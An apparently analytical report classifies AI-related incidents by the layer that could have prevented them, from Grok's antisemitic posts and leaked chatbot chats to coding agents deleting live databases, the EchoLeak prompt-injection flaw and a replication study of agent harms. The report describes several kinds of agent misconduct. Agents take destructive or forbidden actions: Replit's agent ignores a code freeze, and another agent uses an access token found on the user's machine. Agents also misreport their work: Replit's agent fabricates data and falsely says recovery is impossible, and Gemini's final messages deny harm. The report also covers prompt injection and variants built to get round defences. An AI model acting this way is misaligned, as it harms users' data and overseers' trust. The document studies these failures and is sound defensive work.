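In July, the faulty instructions came from xAI itself. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, the company told Grok in its public prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. According to Fortune (2025), the prompt added that such claims had to be substantiated. Then, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a software update began adding outdated instructions to Grok's input.

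Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies.

xAI then ran "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three passages it blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused. It deleted the old instructions, reworked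 the surrounding code and published the new prompt.

The ablations are close to a matched control, although xAI published only its conclusion, not the results. They support assigning the July incident to the system prompt layer, since leaving out those lines would probably have prevented the posts. The harm was also foreseeable, because in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users got it to post racist messages.

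There is a serious case for placing this incident under post-training instead of the code. The three passages asked for bluntness and mimicry, not antisemitism, and a model with firmer training might have refused to produce antisemitic content despite them. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk seemed to disagree. According to Maginative, he posted on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

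Some later evidence supports Musk's view. New York Times tests, described by The Decoder, found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, while its answers on social topics still leaned left. So prompt edits changed a lot, but not everything. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records further racist posts in March 2026, long after xAI had removed the July instructions. A reviewer could test this by giving the same instructions and threads to several models with different post-training. If most of them refused, the incident's code should move to post-training.

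xAI's process is the last qualifying layer. The company noticed the posts only on the morning of 8 July, hours after the update, despite its promise of round-the-clock monitoring. Publishing the prompt didn't help much either, because the harmful lines came from code that added them separately. A test of the complete text Grok received could have caught them.

Editing a prompt can quickly limit damage, as OpenAI also found with the GPT-4o update, but it often fixes only one symptom. A week after the July posts, xAI discovered that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and could pick up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked for what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis (Willison, 2025).

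### Private chats in public places

A chatbot can answer every question well and still harm its users if the interface misleads them about who can read the conversation. Designers can prevent this by choosing a safe default, which protects people who do nothing, or by adding a warning, which helps only those who read and understand it. They can also add a confirmation screen that interrupts users before their choice takes effect. Removing the risky option protects everyone, but also takes it away from people who wanted it.

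In 2025 OpenAI tried letting ChatGPT users make shared conversations appear in search engines. Chats were private by default, and a user had to choose one to share and then tick a box labelled "make this chat discoverable". Small text underneath warned that this allowed the chat to be shown in web searches, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*.

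Fortune (2025) reports that Google nevertheless indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. The conversations didn't directly identify users, but several contained details that could help identify them. After Fast Company reported on the search results, OpenAI removed the feature and began working with search engines to take the pages down. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

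Some people presumably wanted an audience, so the figure of 4,500 doesn't measure how many made a mistake. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that a "material volume" of users had published their chats inadvertently, but he gave no number (Willison, 2025). Stuckey's explanation also suggests that users published chats by accident.

Meta had already had a similar problem in June 2025, when people were posting medical details, legal problems and confessions to the public "Discover" feed in its Meta AI app. Some seemed to think that the Share button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). Meta said that nothing reached the feed unless the user chose to post it. DIGIT objects that many users didn't know they were making that choice, and that deleting a post later may not undo the damage.

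The Meta posts were also easier to trace because people logged in to the app with their Instagram or Facebook accounts. A reporter for 404 Media could easily connect almost all of the sensitive chats to real people. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, blamed the lack of clear icons, familiar cues and "strong friction" before a chat went public.

Both cases belong to the interface layer. No change to the model would have helped, because the models' behavior didn't cause the harm. Meta could have shown users a preview of the public post, with their name on it, and asked them to confirm. OpenAI could have done the same or left out the search option, which it later removed. OpenAI also had good reason to expect mistakes, since users of Meta's app had been publishing posts by accident for weeks.

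### Grok's image editor

Warnings and confirmations work best when the user wants to avoid the harm. They do little when the user intends the harm and someone else suffers it, as happened with Grok's image editing. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that the tool produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, thousands of which appeared to show minors.

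X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then changed its approach under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 14 January 2026, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced location-based blocks where such images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

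A paywall is an interface control, and it probably reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. A better control would have let only the person who posted a photo request edits. This would have stopped strangers from altering a picture with a single reply, although they could still have saved it and used another tool.

The ban on certain edits addresses the harm more directly. If X enforces it with software that checks requests and finished images, the ban belongs under tooling. Such a check was feasible, because X announced one within weeks of the outcry, and the harm was foreseeable, because "nudify" apps were already notorious. Post-training could have made the model refuse more often, but a user can keep rewording a request until one succeeds, so the main code is tooling.

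A reliable block would probably have prevented a large share of these images. Some offenders would have turned to open models and dedicated apps, but those were already available before December, and Grok still attracted an enormous number of requests as soon as it made undressing someone as easy as posting a reply.

It is less clear how well X's measures worked. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the British media regulator, Ofcom, called them a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. A European Commission official said the Commission wasn't convinced by them. Ofcom is also examining whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Such an assessment is the last point at which X could have stopped the launch, so X's process is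 the last layer that could have prevented the harm.

### Watching the driver

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly, so the interface includes the car's checks that the driver is paying attention. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for example because Autopilot wasn't in use or the other vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Autopilot encouraged more trust than its weak checks on drivers justified, leaving a "critical safety gap".

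In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to change their software. The update enlarged the warning text on some models, tightened monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended drivers from using Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. By the end of 2025, almost 99% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

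In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the changes were enough, after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The table compares these crashes with the earlier ones, using the counts in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and lists a possible control for each kind of crash.

| Kind of crash | Before the recall | With the update | Possible control | Layer |
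|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) | Check that the driver is watching the road | Interface |
| Car loses grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) | Switch Autopilot off in those conditions | Tooling |
| Driver cancels the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) | Switch off cruise control as well | Interface |

The mix of crashes hardly changed after the recall, so there is no sign that it fixed one kind much better than the others. But twenty crashes are too few to rule that out, and they don't show whether crashes became rarer per mile. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage driven with and without the update, which is needed to calculate that rate.

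Other findings give more specific reasons for doubt. NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera and found that the update did not change when the warnings began. The option that switched off steering and cruise control together was not the default on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving. Because drivers have to find and enable this option, it will mostly protect those who already know about the problem.

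The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers adapt to attention warnings in partial automation systems. Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. The car checked attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

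Although escalated warnings dropped, drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the alerts. They had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. The sample is small and the car lacked the recall update, so the study can't show whether the recall worked. It does show that a warning can train people to satisfy the sensor without paying more attention.

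More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The cars may have been using Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving, and the videos are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

The problem also extends beyond Tesla. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Fortune (2026) that Tesla's high crash count partly reflects better reporting, so the count is no basis for ranking manufacturers.

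The crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided belong under interface. Better driver monitoring was feasible, since NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and found its checks on driver attention weak. Tesla's instructions to stay attentive don't change this classification, because a company can foresee that some people will ignore instructions. The crashes on slippery roads belong under tooling, though this is less certain. Tesla already advised against using Autopilot in such conditions, and it later released a separate update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning.

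### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI has also argued that a user broke its rules, but the cause of the harm is much harder to establish. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August.

Their allegations about training are that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to encourage emotional dependence, and that it cut the model's safety testing to about a week to launch it before a Google product. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they added that OpenAI had twice relaxed its guidance on suicide, so that the model would continue conversations it had previously been instructed to refuse.

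They also allege that OpenAI didn't verify Adam's age and gave parents no controls. They claim that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. It also said that its terms required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards.

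The state suits make a broader claim. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's October article *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

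These are all claims by parties to a dispute, and only a few relevant facts are firmly established. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the following month. The sycophantic GPT-4o update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because its release began 13 days later.

Parental controls were therefore feasible by late 2025, and probably earlier. But an age check would have prevented harm only if the product then treated teenagers differently. The working rule would assign the code to that safer treatment, such as a model trained to respond better or software that ended the chat and alerted a parent.

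If the figure of 377 flagged messages is right, OpenAI could already detect the danger but lacked an adequate response. Designing one is difficult. Alerts might bring help in time, but false alarms could expose teenagers' private thoughts, and some teenagers might stop confiding in anyone. The complaint doesn't show which effect would have been larger for Adam.

The chatbot's responses are easier to assign to a layer than the death is. If the alleged conversations are accurate, better post-training could probably have prevented at least some of the harmful replies. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a falling rate of bad responses, which suggests that developers can reduce them. But to assign the death to a layer, a reviewer would need evidence that a particular control would more likely than not have saved Adam's life. Neither the complaint nor OpenAI's reply settles that.

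## Which harms could tighter tools and permissions have prevented?

The damage an AI agent can do depends heavily on the tools and credentials people give it, which can let it delete files, send emails and spend money. Some of the best-documented cases involve coding agents. Several have deleted companies' live databases, and the owners or their hosting companies published detailed accounts.

### The Replit deletion

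In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent writes, tests and runs the code for an app that the user describes in ordinary language, a practice known as "vibe coding". On 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, and it then deleted his live database.

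This happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes.

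Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing. That explanation is weak evidence, especially from a system that was wrong about the rollback. The setup is better documented. Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, and the agent could write to it directly, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

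Replit soon announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

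The working rule assigns this deletion to tooling. Separate databases were feasible, since Replit announced them within 72 hours. The harm was foreseeable, because a company that offers a way to undo an agent's database changes must expect some bad ones. Instructions were not enough, since the agent broke another freeze within seconds when Lemkin tried to impose one two days after the deletion. Better post-training might have made the agent respect the freeze, but Lemkin's account doesn't show whether any model available at the time would reliably have done so. The interface is the last qualifying layer, because Lemkin would almost certainly have refused if Replit had asked him to approve the deletion.

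### Two deletions in 2026

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, he explains how the move destroyed a different site. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated everything as new and started building duplicates.

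Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old state file across so that the agent could tell the two sets apart. The agent instead replaced the current file with the old one and ran a command that destroyed everything the file listed, including the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

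Fortune (2026) calls the root cause a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent propose the destroy command, thought it looked logical and let it run. The incident belongs under tooling because AWS offered a deletion-protection setting that he turned on only afterwards. The last layer that could have prevented it was his own process, and he now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

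The third case, in April, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that the agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. A single request deleted the live database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

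Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token the agent found on the user's machine gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its token creation process didn't make clear which one to choose, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that people could undo them, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the backups had only looked unavailable. Railway also added the same delay to deletions requested by software.

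TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the broad token and the missing confirmation more than the model's decision. As Railway's customer, he had reason to blame the company, but Railway's own account supports him on both points, and it had little to gain by admitting them. This incident is also a tooling case, because the delay alone would have prevented most of the harm, even with the same model and token.

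### Limiting what an agent can do

All three deletions violated least privilege, an old principle of computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires. An agent fixing a staging environment does not need control over the live one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the principle to language models, advising that a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

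The simplest way to limit an agent's access is to use separate credentials. A company gives the agent a password for the development database and keeps the live password where the agent can't read it. The second step is easy to neglect, as PocketOS found when its agent came across a token nobody had meant it to use.

Some agents need to make dangerous changes. A company can require a person to confirm each risky action before the software carries it out, but this works only if the person understands the request. Grigorev saw his agent's plan late in the evening, in a confusing situation, and would probably have approved it. Delayed deletion helps even when someone approves a harmful deletion, because it leaves time to notice the mistake.

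Data-flow tracking is designed for agents that have legitimate access to private data but might send it to the wrong person, a problem that none of the measures above handles well. The software labels each piece of information with its source and limits where that information can go. An AI office assistant could read a stranger's email and a confidential budget, but it couldn't send a message outside the company if the stranger's text had influenced that message.

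### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to give planted instructions less weight, or mark which parts of the text are data, but the NCSC cautions that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a trusted system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

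Tighter tools and permissions could have prevented EchoLeak, a flaw that let instructions hidden in an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee who received the email didn't have to click on anything in it, but *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that Copilot retrieved the text only while the employee was using Copilot for something else.

The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published it in June (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, but said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore has no known victims, unlike the Replit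 deletion.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix could come from models that better separate instructions from data, or from mandatory guardrails in the applications built on them. Microsoft had already tried to block such attacks at several points and failed. If somebody had exploited EchoLeak in 2025, it would have been safer to classify the incident under tooling, because data-flow tracking doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, and nobody had shown that training could make a model do so reliably.

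### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Each of these deletions happened once, so the public accounts can't establish what would have happened under a different setup. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Mengxiao Wang and three colleagues at Texas A&M University tried to find out by experiment. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline with synthetic data, together with a matched control. It then runs AI agents on both versions and compares how often harm occurs:

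τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

In the rebuilt Replit case, M is the model being tested, and its task is to fix a broken search for executives in a demo app during a code freeze. The hazard, H, is a set of software tests that uses the live database. If the model runs those tests to check its fix, they recreate the table of executives and erase all 1,206 records, which is the harm, h. In the control, ¬H ("not H"), the same tests use a temporary database.

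Pr[h | do(H)] is the probability that the model causes the loss when the hazard is present, and Pr[h | do(¬H)] is the probability when it's absent. The difference, τ_M, is the extra risk from the hazard. The "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves. Companies with shared databases may also have less experienced staff or weaker agents, so a simple comparison of real companies couldn't separate the effects of those factors from the effect of the shared database.

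The models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, so τ is about 0.5 when pooled across the models. Lemkin's posts don't establish that tests deleted his data, so this mechanism is partly a reconstruction. But it is plausible, because The Register reports that he later found Replit couldn't guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database.

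Wang and colleagues started with 253 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents found the reports and checked them against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 and found that two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

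After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained, of which 72 had caused real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23), as in the DataTalks.Club deletion, and taking a high-impact step without a check that a human process would require (21). Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Researchers and journalists both choose what to publish, so these counts don't show how often either problem occurs. But they suggest that defences built only for the demonstrated attacks would miss much of the reported harm.

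AI agents then built 108 replications of 96 incidents, for an average of $3.28 each. A model from a different company reviewed each one. Ordinary code, not a model, inspected the final state of the files, accounts or messages to determine whether harm had occurred. This was sensible because Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### How often the models repeated the mistakes

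Five models ran each version at least three times. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which they caused harm. "Unchecked authority" means taking a high-impact step without a suitable check.

| Model | All incidents | All controls | No attacker | Prompt injection | Unchecked authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
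| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% | 43% |

The low rates in the controls are less informative than they look. Before testing any model, the builders ran a reckless scripted agent, and each control was supposed to prevent even that agent from causing the harm, so a careful model could hardly fail there. The more useful finding is that ordinary models doing ordinary tasks ran into the hazard in 18% to 33% of sessions.

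Malicious or altered tools led to harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than prompt injection or sessions with no attacker. In these cases, the user asks the agent to install an add-on, and the agent follows the setup steps as the attacker intended. Every model caused more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, though the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only one percentage point.

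Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the 108 replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 replications (53%). Another 39 reproduced the harm only after the researchers tried older or weaker models, gave agents more turns, or added details of the original product. The remaining 12 never reproduced it, including EchoLeak, where Claude Haiku 4.5 called the planted request an attack and refused. A failure to reproduce is weak evidence of safety, because a model that causes no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true rate of harm of about 20%.

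### Warnings and rules

To find out why agents caused harm, the researchers took the 7 to 11 replications that each model had failed most often and changed one element at a time. Without changes, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. The most effective added text was a note, placed after each tool output, that named the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit case, the note warned that the tests would drop the live database.

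With that note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, but the worst of the other models did so in 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, harm rates were 83% to 98%, so the improvement didn't come from extra text alone. A note that gave the fact without its consequence resulted in rates of 58% to 82%. Restating the user's rule helped little, with rates of 67% to 80%, which fits Lemkin's experience of giving eleven warnings.

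Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash what would happen mattered so much because they had often seen the hazard without working out its consequence. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, for example as a list of files with a size of zero bytes, but the agents' own text never identified it as a danger before they acted.

The warning has a serious limitation as a practical control, though. The researchers could write it because they had built the hazard. If Replit had known that an agent's tests might erase the live database, it could have separated the databases without needing a warning. Warnings are more useful where the dangerous access has to remain, and where software can detect the danger automatically, for example when a command targets a live system.

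Giving the agent a safer option also helped only when the agent was told about it. When agents could run the tests on a temporary database, the harm rate stayed at 67% to 100%, but it fell to between 17% and 60% when the task mentioned this option. A deployer can point out a safer option in the system prompt or the task description, without changing the model.

A rebuild of the first step in the Hugging Face breach also suggests that restricting tools can prevent behavior that a rule doesn't stop. Agents with impossible tasks could ask one another for help on a shared message board. Despite a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 such agents posted, although that version also contained a sentence about scoring that the original reports don't mention. In a separate control without the rule, the configuration listed a read-only server instead of the board, and none posted.

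### Defences and their cost

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the companies' later fixes. For many of these defences, they wrote a variant of the scenario designed to get around the defence. The table adds up the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
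| Checks on tools, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The defences protected different sets of replications, so the percentages don't give a fair ranking. The larger gap between the columns for tool checks is still informative. Many of those checks looked for one form of an action, and the variants achieved the same result in another. For example, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but ignored attachments.

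How well a tool check prevents harm depends on what it tests. In one incident, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which changes whenever the description does.

Asking for confirmation scored perfectly, but the simulated user approved only actions the task asked for. Real people get tired, misunderstand requests and learn to dismiss prompts. Tesla drivers learned to satisfy their cars' attention checks, and Grigorev accepted the plan that destroyed his site.

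Confirmation can also stop useful work, though in this experiment it lowered the completion rate of only one model. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence and 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation. Wang and colleagues think that it probably got stuck waiting, or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without, probably more because the tasks differed than because the interruptions helped. With data-flow tracking, GPT-5.6-luna completed 18 of 27. The experiment gives little reason to think that safer permissions must make agents much less useful, but it can't measure the annoyance or delay for a real user.

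### Is it better to fix the tools than the model?

Wang and colleagues find that differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2%. These data give developers of agents reason to concentrate on tools and permissions, but they don't show that the choice of model hardly matters.

The 2% figure applies to these five models, all in use at about the same time. A factor that barely varies in a sample can matter a great deal and still explain almost none of the variation in outcomes. If every car in a crash study had good brakes, differences in braking would explain few of the crashes, but cars would still need brakes.

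Older models provide some of the missing variation. In 51 replications, none of the five main models caused the harm, but older or weaker models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B did in 23 of them, with no change to the scenario. One of these replicated a real incident in which an agent mistakenly sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. Some of the older or weaker models are much smaller than the main five, so better safety training can't explain all of the improvement, but the change was still in the models rather than the tools.

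A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also did somewhat better. On the 63 replications it ran, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. It avoided harm in five cases where at least four of the others had repeated the harm. Its lead over the best of the five is uncertain, however, because the margin of error runs from 9% to 18%. The 63 also exclude 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 lost to a setup error. The filter may have prevented some harm, but empty replies also keep the agent from doing useful work.

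Models with similar averages can also differ widely in particular cases. All five models caused harm in 18 replications and none did in 51, but in the other 39 only some of them did. Some of those splits will be due to chance, given only a few sessions per model, but others reflect real differences in how models respond to danger. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash consistently took the harmful step even with an explicit warning just before it. GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of its 34.

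The choice of incidents also favours tools. The researchers excluded incidents not caused by an agent's decision and those they could reproduce only by training a model. That was reasonable for an experiment on agents' decisions, but it removed some of the cases where changes to training would be most likely to matter. The matched controls also change only the model's surroundings, so they can show that a different setup would have prevented the harm, but they can't rule out that different training would have prevented it too.

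The way the replications were built may account for part of the 75%. Another AI model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, and in 5 of them, the two versions differed in whether the harm recurred. All the settings were simulated, and most used one simple agent program. The researchers tested ten destructive-action cases in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and harm was about as common as in their own program. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission during the freeze.

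The choice of model matters most for the working rule in the Replit case. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 repeated sessions of that case. If a model ignored the freeze and caused the same deletion in late 2026, a reviewer could reasonably assign the incident to post-training, because another developer had already trained a model that would probably have respected the freeze. Separate databases would still be the stronger protection, because even after 60 sessions without harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 6%, which is far too risky for a company's only copy of its data.

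## Which harms could an organisation's own procedures have prevented?

Safeguards can't prevent harm if the organisation has switched off the technical ones or nobody carries out the human checks. Uber had both problems in March 2018, when one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Official inquiries are the best evidence on such failures, because investigators can demand documents and question the people involved. Inquiries and rulings describe organisations that left out a check, used a system for a decision it couldn't properly make, or carried on after people had reported errors.

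### Uber's test car

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

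The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard if that could only make a crash less severe. The operator in the driver's seat was responsible for stopping the car, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

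The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

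After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for braking, so it could have left the Volvo system on. Under the working rule, the crash therefore belongs to tooling. The last qualifying layer is Uber's supervision of its operators.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to test more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the footage unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber used the footage to identify 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, so it knew before the crash that some operators weren't watching the road.

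In Uber's simulation of the Herzberg crash, its September 2018 software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This suggests better software would have prevented her death, though a reviewer would need to know whether Uber could have had it ready by the time of the crash in March. Better software would have made other crashes rarer but not prevented them all, because a system still under development will make mistakes its designers haven't anticipated. It can also make human monitoring less reliable, since research cited by the NTSB shows that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures when it seldom fails.

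### Robert Williams's arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a store's security video of a shoplifter. According to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match.

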